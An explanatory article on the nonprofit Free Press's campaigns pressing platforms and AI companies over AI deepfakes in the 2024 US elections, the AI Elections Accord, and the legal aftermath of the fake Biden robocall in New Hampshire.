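# Free Press campaigns on AI-generated disinformation in the 2024 US elections

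## Who Free Press is and why it campaigned on AI in elections

Free Press is a US nonprofit that campaigns on media and technology policy. Robert W. McChesney, John Nichols and Josh Silver started it to fight the concentration of media ownership, and it incorporated on 14 August 2003 with a handful of staff in a small apartment in Northampton, Massachusetts, according to its own timeline. Its early campaigns were about broadcast ownership and net neutrality, the principle that internet providers should treat all traffic alike. Before the 2024 US elections, it took up the question of what social-media and AI companies should do about realistic AI-made fakes of politicians.

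Free Press states on its *About* page that its purpose is to give people "a voice in the crucial decisions that shape our media". It takes no money from business, government or political parties and is funded by foundation grants and individual gifts. Its lobbying arm, Free Press Action, is a legally separate organisation because US tax law limits how much a charity may lobby. Free Press described itself as nonpartisan in a filing to the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection agency, but it is not neutral about Donald Trump. After the 2016 election it wrote that the only option was "resistance", and in 2025 it published a catalogue of nearly 200 government attacks on free speech. This stance is relevant to its work on platforms, where its leading example of disinformation is what it calls the Big Lie, the false claim that the 2020 presidential election was stolen from Trump.

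Free Press is separate from two organisations with similar names: The Free Press, a news outlet that the journalist Bari Weiss founded, and Free Speech For People, a legal advocacy group that works on money in politics.

Three people led the election work. Nora Benavidez, a lawyer, is senior counsel and director of digital justice and civil rights, and led the research for the two studies the campaign was based on. Jessica J. González has been co-chief executive since January 2020. Free Press' *Tech Companies Are Refusing to Crack Down on Election Lies* (2022) quotes a Washington Post interview in which she asked, "Are we going to have a democracy?" and added that she did not think the platforms took the question seriously. Timothy Karr presented the whole argument to a general audience in a CNN opinion piece of February 2024, *Here’s what’s at risk if Big Tech doesn’t address deceptive AI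 content*.

### Deepfakes, labels and trust and safety teams

A deepfake is realistic audio, image or video, made or altered with AI, that shows a real person saying or doing something they did not. Karr's example is a fake recording that circulated on X (formerly Twitter) during Chicago's 2023 mayoral race, in which the candidate Paul Vallas seemed to condone police violence.

Synthetic content is anything that AI made or substantially altered, whether or not it is deceptive. Platform rules often cover this wider category, not only deepfakes. Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, announced in 2023 that political advertisers would have to disclose certain digital alterations. The lawyers Bruce, Torchinsky and Watkins explain in *Meta and Microsoft Join Google in Effort to Crack Down...* that the rule covers depictions of real people doing things they never did, realistic-looking people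 who do not exist, and events that did not happen.

A disclosure of this kind is a label telling the audience that content is AI-generated. Unlike a ban, a label leaves the content up. An honest advertiser or uploader can easily attach one, but anyone who means to deceive has a strong reason not to, so the platform must find the fake itself. In *Content Moderation in a New Era for AI and Automation*, the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, recommended labels for significantly altered content that could mislead. It also called for enough human reviewers to support the labelling.

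Those reviewers work in trust and safety, the industry's term for the employees who write and enforce a platform's content rules and the outside firms that, as PYMNTS notes, platforms hire for the same job. They handle hate speech and harassment as well as election falsehoods. Misinformation is false information whatever the intent, and it includes disinformation, which people spread to deceive. A moderator often cannot tell from a single post whether the person sharing it meant to deceive.

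### *Empty Promises*, the forerunner

The AI campaign grew out of Free Press' work with Change the Terms, a coalition it co-founded in 2018. The coalition's civil-rights and consumer groups press platforms to act against hate and disinformation. Before the 2022 midterm elections, the coalition drew up 15 demands and spent the summer putting them to Meta, TikTok, Twitter and YouTube. Free Press' *Empty Promises* (2022), published that October, assessed the companies' responses.

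Free Press checked each company's published rules, blog posts and terms of service against each demand and rated the company as meeting it, partly meeting it or failing. Meta fully met two demands by banning calls to arms and applying third-party fact-checking to political ads. TikTok fully met one, the ban on calls to arms, and Twitter and YouTube fully met none. All four failed the demand to drop "newsworthiness" or "public interest" exceptions, which let prominent users post things that would get an ordinary account penalized.

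These grades measure how closely the companies' written policies matched a list that the coalition itself had written. To assess enforcement, Free Press relied on individual posts that had stayed up, such as an unlabeled Facebook post claiming the election was stolen. It conceded that much of the comparison was inconclusive and blamed the companies for disclosing too little. That complaint has some merit, since YouTube reported removing about 4.5 million videos between April and June 2022 but gave no total to compare that number with.

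None of the 15 demands mentioned synthetic content. In the study's diagnosis, the platforms had too little AI and too few staff to catch bad posts. Two of the demands, for more moderators and for better labelling of misleading election content, later carried over into the AI campaign almost unchanged.

### *Big Tech Backslide*

The second study, *Big Tech Backslide*, published on 7 December 2023, covered November 2022 to November 2023. In its release, Free Press (2023) reported that Meta, Twitter and YouTube had removed 17 policies that guarded against hate and disinformation, and had laid off more than 40,000 employees and contractors. Benavidez presented the findings the same day to a committee of the Canadian House of Commons. In *Testimony of Nora Benavidez, Free Press* (Benavidez, 2023), she put the layoffs at "nearly 41,000" and added that the companies had loosened their privacy policies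 to give AI tools access to user data.

Independent reporting confirms the main rollbacks. Axios' *Big Tech rolls back misinformation measures ahead of 2024* (2023) reports that Twitter stopped enforcing its rule on COVID misinformation in November 2022, a month after Elon Musk bought the company, and restored the accounts of prominent election deniers the following January. In June 2023 YouTube stopped removing claims that the 2020 election was stolen. MediaPost's *Report Blasts Social Platforms For Changing Course On Misinformation, Political Ads* lists two more changes that Free Press criticised: X allowed political advertising again for the first time since 2019, and Meta let advertisers question the result of the 2020 presidential election.

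The YouTube decision is the most telling of these. In August 2022, YouTube executives assured Change the Terms that theirs was the only platform still removing Big Lie content, and described this as a deliberate policy choice. YouTube dropped the policy ten months later. The assurance also implies that other platforms had begun to scale back enforcement before the year that Free Press studied, and before Musk bought Twitter.

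Free Press's total of 17 dropped rules covers three companies and counts every rule equally. It does not show how often a company had enforced a rule before dropping it. In an article carried by Poynter (2023) in July 2023, the fact-checking outlet PolitiFact looked at election-misinformation policies on YouTube, Twitter, TikTok and Meta and found most of them unchanged since the 2022 midterms. Both findings can be true because Free Press also looked at other kinds of rules and covered a period four months longer. The platforms had not scrapped most of their election rules, though the total alone could easily give that impression. PolitiFact was worried about uneven enforcement and the loss of staff.

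AI is a smaller part of these proposals than the later campaign might suggest. Benavidez's statement in the release names deepfakes as one of five threats to the 2024 elections. None of the six recommendations to companies mentions AI. They ask for reinvestment in staff, the return of disinformation policies, special measures in time for the February primaries, equal rules for politicians, better review of political ads across languages, and more disclosure. Only the requests to lawmakers include guardrails on AI. Two months later, Karr described the December recommendations to the companies as guardrails against the abuse of AI tools. That description is fair if deepfakes are mainly a new kind of post for the companies' old moderation teams to catch, which is roughly what Free Press believed.

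### What the 40,000 layoffs show

The layoff figure counts people who left the companies, whatever their job, and most of it comes from the companies' own announcements. Twitter let go about half of its 7,500 staff in November 2022, and Meta cut 11,000 jobs the same month, about 13% of its workforce, according to Fortune (2023). By May 2023 Meta's announced cuts had reached 21,000, based on figures in AdExchanger (2023). PBS reported that Google, which owns YouTube, cut about 12,000 jobs, or 6% of its staff. The three companies' cuts total almost 37,000.

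Most of those people did not work on elections. Google's cuts reached nearly every part of the company, including its cloud business, the Chrome browser and the Android phone system, and The Information found that recruiters and salespeople were among those laid off. Karr attributes the cuts to Google as a whole, which is more accurate than the release's attribution to YouTube.

The known cuts to safety staff are far smaller, in the hundreds of posts rather than the tens of thousands. AdExchanger, summarising CNBC reporting, lists cuts of 200 content moderators at Meta, more than 100 employees working on platform integrity and 16 members of Instagram's well-being group. Twitter laid off 15% of its trust and safety staff and reduced its ethical-AI team from 17 people to one. Google cut a third of a unit that worked on misinformation and radicalisation. The list is surely incomplete, and contractors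 are especially hard to count.

The losses still mattered. A specialist team cut from 17 people to one has in effect closed, and a company-wide headcount would not show that. Meta also disbanded a team that was building a tool for outside fact-checkers to add comments to misleading articles, and the project ended. The figure of 40,000 is therefore good evidence of general cuts that included safety work, but it doesn't show how many moderators were left for 2024, which the argument depends on.

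### The companies' reasons

The companies attributed the job cuts to costs. Karr quotes Google citing a "different economic reality" and Meta saying that earlier investments had not paid off as it expected. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, also said he wanted "a more optimal ratio of engineers" to other employees, in a statement that Recruiting News Network reproduces. That goal bears more directly on safety teams, which employ many people who are not engineers. Benavidez argued that Musk and Zuckerberg had acted to "maximize their profits and minimize their accountability". The cuts are consistent with either explanation. An AFP report that NDTV published in September 2023 mentions both cost-cutting and pressure from right-wing groups, which accused Meta and Google of suppressing speech.

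When YouTube stopped removing false claims about the 2020 election, it acknowledged that the removals had curbed some misinformation. But in a statement quoted by PolitiFact, it said they could also curtail political speech "without meaningfully reducing the risk of violence or other real-world harm". It kept its rules against false information on when, where and how to vote. Twitter said it had dropped its rules because its election policy was meant for use during elections and Joe Biden had by then been president for more than a year, according to the Columbia Journalism Review.

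Some critics thought particular rules deserved to go. The libertarian magazine Reason (2022) objected that Twitter's ban on COVID misinformation had covered arguably or even verifiably true statements because they departed from official guidance. This objection is a problem for Free Press's count, which treats each removed policy as a lost protection. It applies less to a deepfake rule, because a recording can often settle whether a person said the words.

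### The argument, premise by premise

Free Press's case for putting staff and rules first has four steps.

1. AI makes convincing fakes cheap.
2. Social-media platforms spread them.
3. The companies have cut the people and rules that used to limit the spread.
4. So the first remedy is to restore them.

The first premise, that AI had made fakes cheap and easy to produce, was already hard to dispute in 2023. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, describes a market full of low-cost tools that require no coding. It sees this partly as a benefit, because small campaigns can now make advertising that only rich ones could afford before. That is one reason to regulate deception rather than all synthetic content. However, the low cost of making fakes does not show that they change votes, and researchers have since questioned the more alarming predictions, including in *Don't Panic Yet*,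 an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute.

On the second premise, *Empty Promises* cites research from New York University's business school, which found that YouTube's algorithms often favour videos that provoke negative emotions. They would presumably also favour a fake designed to outrage viewers. The premise does not cover telephone calls and private messages, where a platform's moderators see little or nothing.

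The argument depends mostly on its third premise, that companies cut staff and rules that had worked. The companies clearly made cuts, but the old safeguards had probably helped only to a degree, and not enough. Karr himself wrote that even at their 2020 size the teams "struggled to stop the spread of disinformation" about the result. However, researchers at New York University's Center for Social Media and Politics found that YouTube's stricter policies in the weeks after the 2020 vote had positive effects across several platforms, according to Poynter. Free Press also points to Meta's emergency "break-glass" measures of 2020, which Benavidez, relying on the whistleblower Frances Haugen, credits with keeping some violent and extremist content from going viral.

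That makes the fourth step weaker than Free Press's language suggests, since a return to 2020 would restore a system that had failed its hardest test. A better argument for the step is that a ban on deepfakes does little if a company has nobody to judge the borderline cases. The legal-policy site Just Security reviewed technology companies' promises on AI and elections and found that their policies did not specify how they would enforce the new rules. It thought review by staff was less likely after the layoffs.

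The companies have since moved further from what Free Press demanded. In January 2025 Meta said it would replace professional fact-checking in the United States with notes written by users. Free Press' *Meta's Abandonment of Content Moderation and Fact Checking* (2025) condemned the decision. The free-speech group FIRE welcomed it, partly because the changes would reduce wrongful flagging by automatic systems. In March 2026 Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) reported that more advanced AI would take over work from contractors. If such systems can catch fakes as well as people do, there is much less reason to rehire staff, as Free Press demanded. The digital-rights group EFF is doubtful, and says that Meta's heavier use of automation during the pandemic set back transparency, free expression and users' chances of appeal. The models of 2026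 are much more capable than those of 2020, so that record is only a partial guide.

In early 2024 the dispute was still about staffing. That February, 20 technology companies signed the AI Elections Accord, a voluntary pledge against deceptive AI election content. Karr's first two objections were that the accord did not ban political deepfakes outright and that no signatory had agreed to rebuild its election teams.

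## What Free Press asked of platforms and AI companies, and what they answered

### The AI Elections Accord

The companies announced the accord at the Munich Security Conference on 16 February 2024. Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, TikTok and X were among the first 20 signatories, and the total later reached 27. *A Tech Accord to Combat Deceptive Use of AI in 2024 Elections* (Munich Security Conference, 2024) covers only convincing AI-made audio, video and images that either fake the appearance, voice or actions of candidates, election officials and other key figures, or misinform people about when, where and how to vote. It does not cover AI-written text, or models meant for research or mainly for business customers.

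The eight commitments ran only through 2024. The signatories promised to develop ways to mark AI-made media, such as watermarks and signed records of a file's origin, and to assess their own models for election risks. They would look for deceptive fakes on their platforms and respond to any they found. They would also share tools with one another, publish their policies, consult outside experts and help educate the public.

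The eight promises were worded so loosely that a platform could keep them all and still leave a deepfake of a candidate online. Companies committed to "seeking to detect" fakes and "working toward" attaching machine-readable marks "as appropriate".

The signatories had reasons for this. They wrote that no technical method could fully solve the problem, that conventional editing could deceive people too, and that AI could help defenders work in many languages and keep up with the volume of fakes. Platforms were to protect "educational, documentary, artistic, satirical, and political expression", and a flat ban on altered images of politicians would cover much political comedy. A voluntary pledge could also start without waiting for legislatures. Senators Mark Warner, a Democrat, and Lindsey Graham, a Republican, called the pledge "a constructive step forward" in a statement quoted by Good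 Morning America, but added that it was too early to know how well it would work.

Free Press replied the same day in *Big Tech's Voluntary Accord* (2024), where Nora Benavidez argued that companies could not "simply tech around this problem". She called for human review of content and of every political ad purchase, and for moderators who knew the local language and context. She also wanted the companies to publish how they review, label and rank AI-generated content.

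Benavidez asked for a "human-centered review process for all moderation decisions", which she went on to describe as people overseeing, auditing and training automated tools. That is much more modest than the quoted wording, which taken literally would be unworkable for a platform the size of YouTube. Part of her reason was to protect free expression. She argued that without staff who understand a language, a company cannot tell when its software is flagging legitimate posts.

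That month, the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights (2024) gave some support to this emphasis on platforms. It judged that the leading technological threat to the year's elections was the spread of false, hateful and violent content on social media, rather than the creation of content with AI. This is a stronger argument for moderators than for special rules on AI.

### Six demands to 12 platforms

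On 9 April 2024 a coalition that Free Press had organised, with more than 200 civil-society organisations, researchers and journalists, wrote to the heads of 12 platforms. Free Press' *More Than 200 Groups Urge Leading Tech Platforms to Implement Election-Integrity Policies* (2024) lists them as Discord, Google, Instagram, Meta, Pinterest, Reddit, Rumble, Snap, TikTok, Twitch, X and YouTube. The coalition wanted substantive answers by 22 April. Free Press put the same six demands in a public petition, Free Press' *Tell Big Tech Companies*:

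1. Reinstate election-integrity policies (rules against false claims about voting, candidates or results) and hire enough staff to enforce them across languages.
2. Enforce rules against lies and hate in political ads, have people review the ads, and label any that contain generative AI.
3. Require disclosure of AI-generated political content, ban deepfakes in political ads, promote factual election content, and set election rules for generative AI products, with staff behind them.
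4. Limit the spread of flagged election content until someone has reviewed it.
5. Hold influencers, public figures and candidates to the same standards as everyone else.
6. Publish moderation and enforcement practices.

Most of these requests would have made sense before generative AI existed. The two specific to AI were to label AI-generated political content and to ban deepfakes in political ads. Under these rules, a user could post an AI-made video of a candidate if it carried a label, but a campaign could not pay to run it.

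Members of the coalition described the ban in different ways. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, or EPIC (2024), which signed the letter, summarised it as "prohibiting political deepfakes", with no mention of ads. By October Free Press was describing it as a ban on the "misleading use" of deepfakes in ads. A ban on all deepfakes in ads would remove an obviously satirical ad, as well as one in which a candidate uses AI to deliver a speech in another language. A ban on only misleading deepfakes would probably allow both.

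None of the letter's 12 recipients mainly developed AI models. Google, Meta and Snap had their own AI products, so the demand for usage rules applied to them. OpenAI and Microsoft had both signed the accord but did not get the letter. Free Press was mostly trying to change how platforms handled fakes after people posted them.

### *Democracy Deferred*

Eight of the 12 companies answered. *Democracy Deferred* (Benavidez and González, 2024), published on 25 April, graded the replies as adequate, partial, insufficient or fail. No company earned "adequate". Reddit, Snapchat and TikTok got "partial"; Google, Meta, Pinterest and YouTube got "insufficient"; and Discord, Rumble, Twitch and X failed (Free Press, 2024). There were 11 grades for 12 companies because Meta also answered for Instagram and the two shared a grade. Google also answered for YouTube, but Free Press graded the two separately.

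None of the companies gave a plain yes or no to the six demands or a timetable for meeting them, and none promised to remove Big Lie content. Free Press interpreted TikTok's answer on staffing in two ways. *Civil-Society Leaders Assess Big Tech Election-Integrity Efforts in Momentous Election Year* (2024), published two days before the full study, reported that only TikTok had committed to hiring more human reviewers. In the study, Benavidez and González wrote that no platform had. TikTok had told them that it employed 40,000 people in trust and safety and planned to spend $2 billion on the work, but it had not promised to expand the operation.

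The answers on AI and political advertising varied more, as Benavidez and González reported them:

| Company | Deepfakes in political ads | Labels for AI content | Grade |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Meta | No ban | Advertisers must disclose AI in certain cases; "Made with AI" labels on posts where Meta detects AI or the uploader declares it | Insufficient |
| Google and YouTube | No clear ban; YouTube bars doctored content that risks "egregious harm" | Disclosure in ads only where Google verifies election advertisers | Insufficient |
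| Reddit | Banned | Ads with synthetic content need a clear disclosure | Partial |
| Snap | Staff check every political ad for misleading AI | No promise to label every ad that uses AI | Partial |
| TikTok | Takes no political ads | Labels synthetic content | Partial |
| X | No substantive answer | No substantive answer | Fail |

The United States is one of the places where Google verifies election advertisers, so the gap that Free Press criticised in Google's rule was mostly in other countries. The table therefore makes the rule look worse than it was for American voters. The criticism was still fair, because Free Press had written to the companies about elections worldwide.

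The overall grades are a rough guide at best. Benavidez and González gave no formula for combining six answers into one grade, and a company could fail for not replying, whatever its rules were. Pinterest refused campaign ads, as TikTok did, and promised to treat prominent accounts like any others, which TikTok did not. It still got a lower grade than TikTok, perhaps because TikTok said more about languages and AI labels.

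Benavidez and González also said they had not evaluated whether the platforms enforced their policies, and they blamed the companies for restricting access to the data this would require. That autumn, the campaign group Global Witness found that TikTok had approved half of its test ads containing false election information, even though TikTok banned political ads. In the title of its report, Global Witness credited YouTube with succeeding where TikTok and Facebook failed, although Free Press had given YouTube a lower grade than TikTok.

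### "No Deepfakes for Democracy" and the Harris video

Free Press then joined 39 other groups in a letter solely about deepfakes, addressed to the heads of Meta, Snap, TikTok, YouTube and X. The advocacy group Accountable Tech organised it under the name "No Deepfakes for Democracy". The letter is undated, but it links to an article of 29 July 2024 and was online by 16 September.

They asked for more than the April coalition had. Accountable Tech's *40 Civil Society Orgs Demand Big Tech Take Action to Prevent Deepfakes* (2024) called on platforms to detect and prohibit deceptive deepfakes of candidates, election officials and election processes, whether or not anyone had paid to promote them. It also called on platforms to label all AI-generated political content, and on creators to name the AI tool they had used. The groups wanted similar protection in other countries voting later that year,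 and access for researchers to data on how deepfakes spread. They exempted entertainment and satire "easily recognized as manipulated media".

One of their main examples was a video of Kamala Harris, then the likely Democratic nominee for president, that Elon Musk had shared on X on 26 July. Its creator had taken the visuals from a real Harris campaign ad and replaced the narration with an AI clone of her voice. The technology newsletter Platformer reports in *Welcome to the shitpost election* that the voice called President Biden senile and Harris "a diversity hire". The creator had labelled the video a parody, but Musk left the label off and wrote only "This is amazing", with a laughing emoji. Swenson (2024) reported in *Elon Musk shares video with AI-generated voice of Kamala Harris* that the post had more than 123 million views. Two days after sharing the video, Musk made clear that it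 was satire and pinned the creator's original to his profile, according to ABC News' *A parody ad shared by Elon Musk clones Kamala Harris' voice*.

X's rule, as quoted in The Decoder's *Elon Musk shares AI faked video of Kamala Harris on X*, covered media that someone had "significantly and deceptively altered" and that was likely to cause widespread confusion on public issues. The consumer-advocacy group Public Citizen called Musk's post a clear violation and asked X to remove it, arguing that the cloned voice was nearly indistinguishable from Harris's and that calling the video a parody afterwards did not help. Platformer, however, thought it "fairly self-evident" that the video was a parody.

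Both descriptions can be accurate. A sound-alike voice can fool someone who half-listens while scrolling, even if the script makes the joke clear to anyone who hears it through. But the groups had exempted easily recognised satire, and reasonable people could disagree about whether this video qualified. The April ban would not have covered the video, because it was not a paid ad. The demands for labels and for equal treatment of prominent accounts fit the case best. But Musk reposted the video without the creator's label, so a label would have had to stay attached to the file or come from X.

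The video also appears to dominate the campaign's statistics. *The Rising Threat of Deepfakes* (Juarez, 2024), written for Accountable Tech, reported that more than ten viral deepfakes about the US election had reached over 140 million viewers since January. If that total includes Musk's post, the post accounts for nearly nine-tenths of it, and the total mostly measures the reach of one prominent account whose owner also owned the platform. View counts can also overstate how many people saw a video, because one person can view it more than once.

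### The eve of the election

Free Press revisited its April grades on 31 October 2024, five days before the vote. Benavidez and Karr (2024), in *Tracking Platform Integrity on the Eve of the Election*, judged the online landscape worse than in previous election cycles. They had met with TikTok and X on 28 October. Meta sent links to its election plans but did not agree to meet, and YouTube did not answer.

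X told Benavidez and Karr that Community Notes was enough to moderate content. Volunteers write corrections to posts, and a note appears publicly only after contributors who usually disagree have rated it helpful. This gives X some protection against the charge that its staff favour one party, but it also makes the most divisive claims the least likely to get a note in time. Benavidez and Karr cited work by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, Poynter and WIRED to argue that the system missed most disinformation on X.

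The coalition thought TikTok came closest to meeting its demands. TikTok had strengthened its election work and consulted outsiders. It had also laid off hundreds of moderators that month as it shifted work to AI, though none of them handled US election content. Meta was limiting the reach of political posts in general, which held back useful voting information as well as lies. Free Press had asked platforms to slow the spread of flagged posts until someone reviewed them, which costs more than limiting political posts as a whole because it requires reviewers.

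Benavidez and Karr opened with AI tools that let people make fakes faster than ever, but none of the 11 entries in their timeline of developments since April is about a deepfake. The entries cover layoffs, false claims in ads and shrinking access for researchers. Meta had closed CrowdTangle, a tool for tracking how posts spread, and X was charging about $42,000 a month for full access to its data. Reddit letting users opt out of political ads and Musk interviewing Trump are also listed, though neither is obviously a failure.

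The record of those weeks is more mixed than the verdict suggests. The *Social Media Election Policy Tracker*, from Pitt Cyber at the University of Pittsburgh, lists a New York Times report that Meta had no election "war room" in 2024, but also Meta's ban on Russian state media networks and YouTube's plan to highlight voting information.

Benavidez and Karr credited the companies with some progress, including promises by Meta, Google, Snap and YouTube to flag misleading AI content. They attributed this largely to pressure from civil society and researchers. That is plausible but hard to show, and Meta had announced its disclosure rule for political ads in 2023, months before the April letter.

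### What became of the pledges

In February 2025, the Brennan Center's *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI* compared the accord's eight commitments with what the 27 signatories had reported. The companies had three chances to report: a written request from Senator Warner in May 2024, an update for the accord's website that September, and a request from the Brennan Center in December. Eighty-five percent gave Warner some information, but fewer than half used either of the other two chances. Only ElevenLabs, Google, LG AI Research, Microsoft, OpenAI and TikTok responded all three times. On average, the reports addressed about two-thirds of the commitments.

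The companies' answers varied in quality as much as in quantity. Google described specific spending, including €25 million for a fact-checking fund. X wrote that its safety teams "remain alert" to manipulation but gave no detail of what they did. The Brennan Center took every claim at face value because the accord had set no common measures and gave outsiders no way to audit the companies. It called the accord a positive step but wanted enforceable rules, and it suggested that signatories to any future pledge pay into a fund for independent audits. These findings largely bear out Free Press's first reaction. Outsiders could not tell a company that had done nothing from one that had done a lot but kept quiet.

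In April 2024 Meta answered the coalition by pointing to its network of nearly 100 fact-checking organisations working in more than 60 languages. Nine months later it decided to drop its fact-checkers in the United States. In August 2026 the Office of Rep. Kevin Mullin (2026) published a letter in which lawmakers told Meta that its approach to that year's elections was inadequate. They objected to the loss of the fact-checkers and to reports that an automated system could now approve product changes that Meta's safety staff used to review.

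Warner returned to the subject before the 2026 midterm elections. His office's *Warner Pushes Tech Companies to Take Action Against Deepfakes, Maliciously Manipulated Media* (2026) contains a letter of 16 March to 17 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Meta and Google. Warner called the accord and similar efforts "imperfect and no substitute for comprehensive federal legislation", but also "some of the only meaningful interventions" available. The letter is more specific than the accord. Warner asked AI developers to mark everything their products made and to help newsrooms check suspicious media quickly. He asked platforms to screen uploads for those marks and keep a public database of fakes that broke their rules. He did not ask for a ban on political deepfakes. The week before, the National Republican Senatorial Committee had released AI-generated videos of a senator and a Senate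 candidate, so enforcing such a ban would have required platforms to take down a major party's material.

Other groups carried on the 2024 campaign. In Verified Voting's *A Call to Tech Companies* (2026), 24 organisations asked companies to recommit to the accord, label AI content, bring back professional fact-checking, keep people in charge of automated moderation and have chatbots refer questions about voting to election offices. Several of these organisations had signed the deepfakes letter with Free Press two years earlier, but Free Press was not among the 24. It appears to have issued no new list of AI demands to platforms for the midterms. Its *How to Stop Billionaires from Hijacking Our Elections* is about undisclosed political money and the media companies that rich donors control.

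The companies also published plans for the midterms. Google's, *How we're supporting the 2026 U.S. midterm elections* (Richardson, 2026), covers reliable voting information, protection against abuse and security tools for people at high risk. *Democrats warn tech firms of election security 'backsliding' ahead of midterms* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported two weeks before the vote that senior congressional Democrats who oversee intelligence and elections still wanted stronger safeguards against false voting information, foreign influence and deceptive AI content, and had asked the companies for them.

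### Where the sides part

Free Press and the companies were less divided over voluntary action than Free Press's criticism of the accord implies. The April letter asked for voluntary changes, and when the answers disappointed Free Press, it turned to journalists, advertisers, investors and app stores to put pressure on the companies. Its demands differed from the accord mainly in being specific enough to check. Anyone can check whether a company has banned deepfakes in ads, for example, whereas a promise of "working toward" watermarks has no clear endpoint. Vague terms served the companies' interests, but the companies were also promising results from detection methods they knew to be unreliable. Enforceable rules would need a legislature or a regulator, and in the United States they would face objections about compelled speech.

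The argument about automated and human review has changed since 2024, when Free Press could assume that a trained moderator would often recognise a fake. By June 2026 AI-generated images were "all but impossible to discern from genuine ones", according to Bernard (2026), in *How OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic Plan to Handle the 2026 US Midterms*. Chatbots are not a ready substitute for moderators. Ahmed (2026), in *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms*, describes Brennan Center tests in which popular chatbots consistently pushed back against election conspiracies, but most could not identify AI-generated media, even when they had made it themselves. Platforms use specialised detectors that may do better, but much of detection now depends on watermarks and file records, which help only if the developer attaches them and nobody strips them out. People remain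 useful for deciding whether a known fake is a lie, a joke or an authorised translation.

Whether a platform should label or ban a fake depends a good deal on where it appears. A ban is easier to justify for ads, because the platform takes money for them, knows who is paying and can check them before anyone sees them. Reddit's rule shows that a company can ban fakes in ads and still accept political advertising. Ordinary posts are far more numerous and include most of the satire. Labeling one by mistake does less damage than removing it by mistake, which is a good reason to prefer Free Press's narrower demand of April 2024 to the broader one it signed that summer.

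## The Biden robocall and the dispute over federal rules for AI in political ads

The AI fake that drew the heaviest official response of the 2024 campaign was a robocall, which the platform rules Free Press wanted would not have affected. On 21 January, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of people in the state received calls from what sounded like President Biden. The voice used a favourite Biden phrase, "What a bunch of malarkey", and said that voting on Tuesday would only help Republicans elect Donald Trump. It also told listeners, "It's important that you save your vote for the November election." People who vote in a primary can still vote in the general election.

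The calls also used a false caller ID. They displayed the number of a former chair of the state Democratic Party, and the message told people to call that number to stop further calls, according to the New Hampshire Attorney General's Office's *Voter Suppression AI Robocall Investigation Update* (2024). Nomorobo, a call-monitoring service, estimated between 5,000 and 25,000 calls. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates broadcasting and telephone networks, later put the number at nearly 10,000.

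### Steve Kramer and the phone companies

By 6 February, state investigators had traced the calls to Life Corporation, a Texas company, and the carrier Lingo Telecom. Steve Kramer, a political consultant, was behind the message. He was working at the time for Dean Phillips, a congressman challenging Biden for the Democratic nomination. Phillips denied knowing about the scheme, according to NHPR's *Alleged coordinator of faked Biden robocall slapped with $6M fine*. Kramer told an interviewer that he had acted alone, Fortune (2024) reported.

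According to the law firm Perkins Coie's account of the FCC's findings, Kramer admitted writing the script, choosing the caller ID number and hiring an acquaintance to clone the voice. The acquaintance, a New Orleans magician, charged $150. Kramer then hired Voice Broadcasting Corporation, which used Life Corporation to send the calls through the carrier Lingo. Carriers vouch for the numbers that callers display, and the FCC (2024) found that Lingo had wrongly given these calls the highest level of assurance. That made other carriers less likely to notice the false number. The League of Women Voters, a voting-rights group that later sued, says Kramer needed only 36 hours to create and send the messages.

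Kramer said he meant the calls as a warning. In *New Hampshire jury acquits consultant behind AI robocalls mimicking Biden*, Ramer (2025) reports that Kramer testified he often heard from people using AI in campaigns, worried about the lack of regulation, and made a New Year's resolution to act. He also denied that the calls had suppressed turnout, pointing out that Biden won easily as a write-in candidate. But Biden's margin doesn't show how many people stayed home. Kramer could also have given his warning by playing the recording to a few journalists instead of calling thousands of voters from someone else's number.

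### The FCC's ruling on cloned voices

On 8 February 2024 the FCC released a declaratory ruling, which interprets existing law instead of making new law. The Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 restricts calls that use an "artificial or prerecorded voice". The ruling, *Implications of Artificial Intelligence Technologies on Protecting Consumers from Unwanted Robocalls* (2024), classifies a cloned voice as artificial because no person is speaking the words. A caller who uses one therefore needs the recipient's prior consent, unless an exemption applies, and must say at the start who is responsible for the call. The vote was unanimous, and no commenter had opposed this reading.

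The FCC's ruling left AI voices in robocalls legal under the same restrictions as other recorded calls, as the law firm Wiley pointed out in *FCC Extends Regulatory Reach Over AI* (2024), although news reports said the agency had outlawed them. In *FCC Bans Deepfake Robocalls But Can't Solve the Larger Problem*, Public Citizen welcomed the ruling but considered it too weak to protect elections. One reason is that the FCC's exemptions let campaigns make a few recorded calls a month to home landlines without consent. The law regulates consent and caller identification but does not require political messages to be true.

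### Fines, an acquittal and a civil judgment

The FCC fined Kramer under the Truth in Caller ID Act of 2009, which forbids displaying a false number with intent to defraud or cause harm, rather than under this ruling. All five commissioners, Democrats and Republicans, approved the proposed $6 million fine in May 2024. Lingo agreed in August to pay $1 million, and the agency imposed Kramer's fine in September. Kramer would have faced the same charge if he had hired a human impressionist, and the law would not cover a deepfake posted on social media, which has no caller ID.

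New Hampshire charged Kramer with 11 felony counts of voter suppression and 11 counts of impersonating a candidate, but a jury acquitted him of all 22 in June 2025. His lawyers argued that the suppression law did not apply because the primary was a meaningless straw poll that the Democratic National Committee had not sanctioned. They also argued that he could not have impersonated a candidate, because the message never gave Biden's name and Biden had not put himself on the ballot. Jurors could have accepted those arguments and still believed the calls were harmful, and state legislators could close both gaps in the law without mentioning AI.

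The League of Women Voters and three voters had sued in March 2024. Lingo settled, and the other two companies accepted a consent judgment acknowledging that the call "had the potential to intimidate voters", the League of Women Voters reported. Kramer never responded to the suit. A magistrate judge recommended judgment against him on all four claims, under the Voting Rights Act, the 1991 telephone law and two state laws. The *Report and Recommendation* (2025) from the US District Court for the District of New Hampshire explains that the acquittal did not prevent a civil judgment, because the civil claims rested on different statutes and a lower standard of proof. Each voter was due $2,500, tripled to $7,500 because Kramer had acted knowingly.

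The court entered judgment on 21 November 2025 and barred Kramer from running such schemes nationwide. The League called this a "critical precedent", but its value as precedent is limited. Because Kramer defaulted, the court treated the League's factual allegations as true. The magistrate judge also assumed, without deciding, that private parties may sue under the relevant part of the Voting Rights Act, a point on which courts disagree. A March 2025 decision in the case probably matters more. In it, the court rejected a contested motion to dismiss and held that the robocall, as the League described it, could count as an attempt to intimidate or coerce voters.

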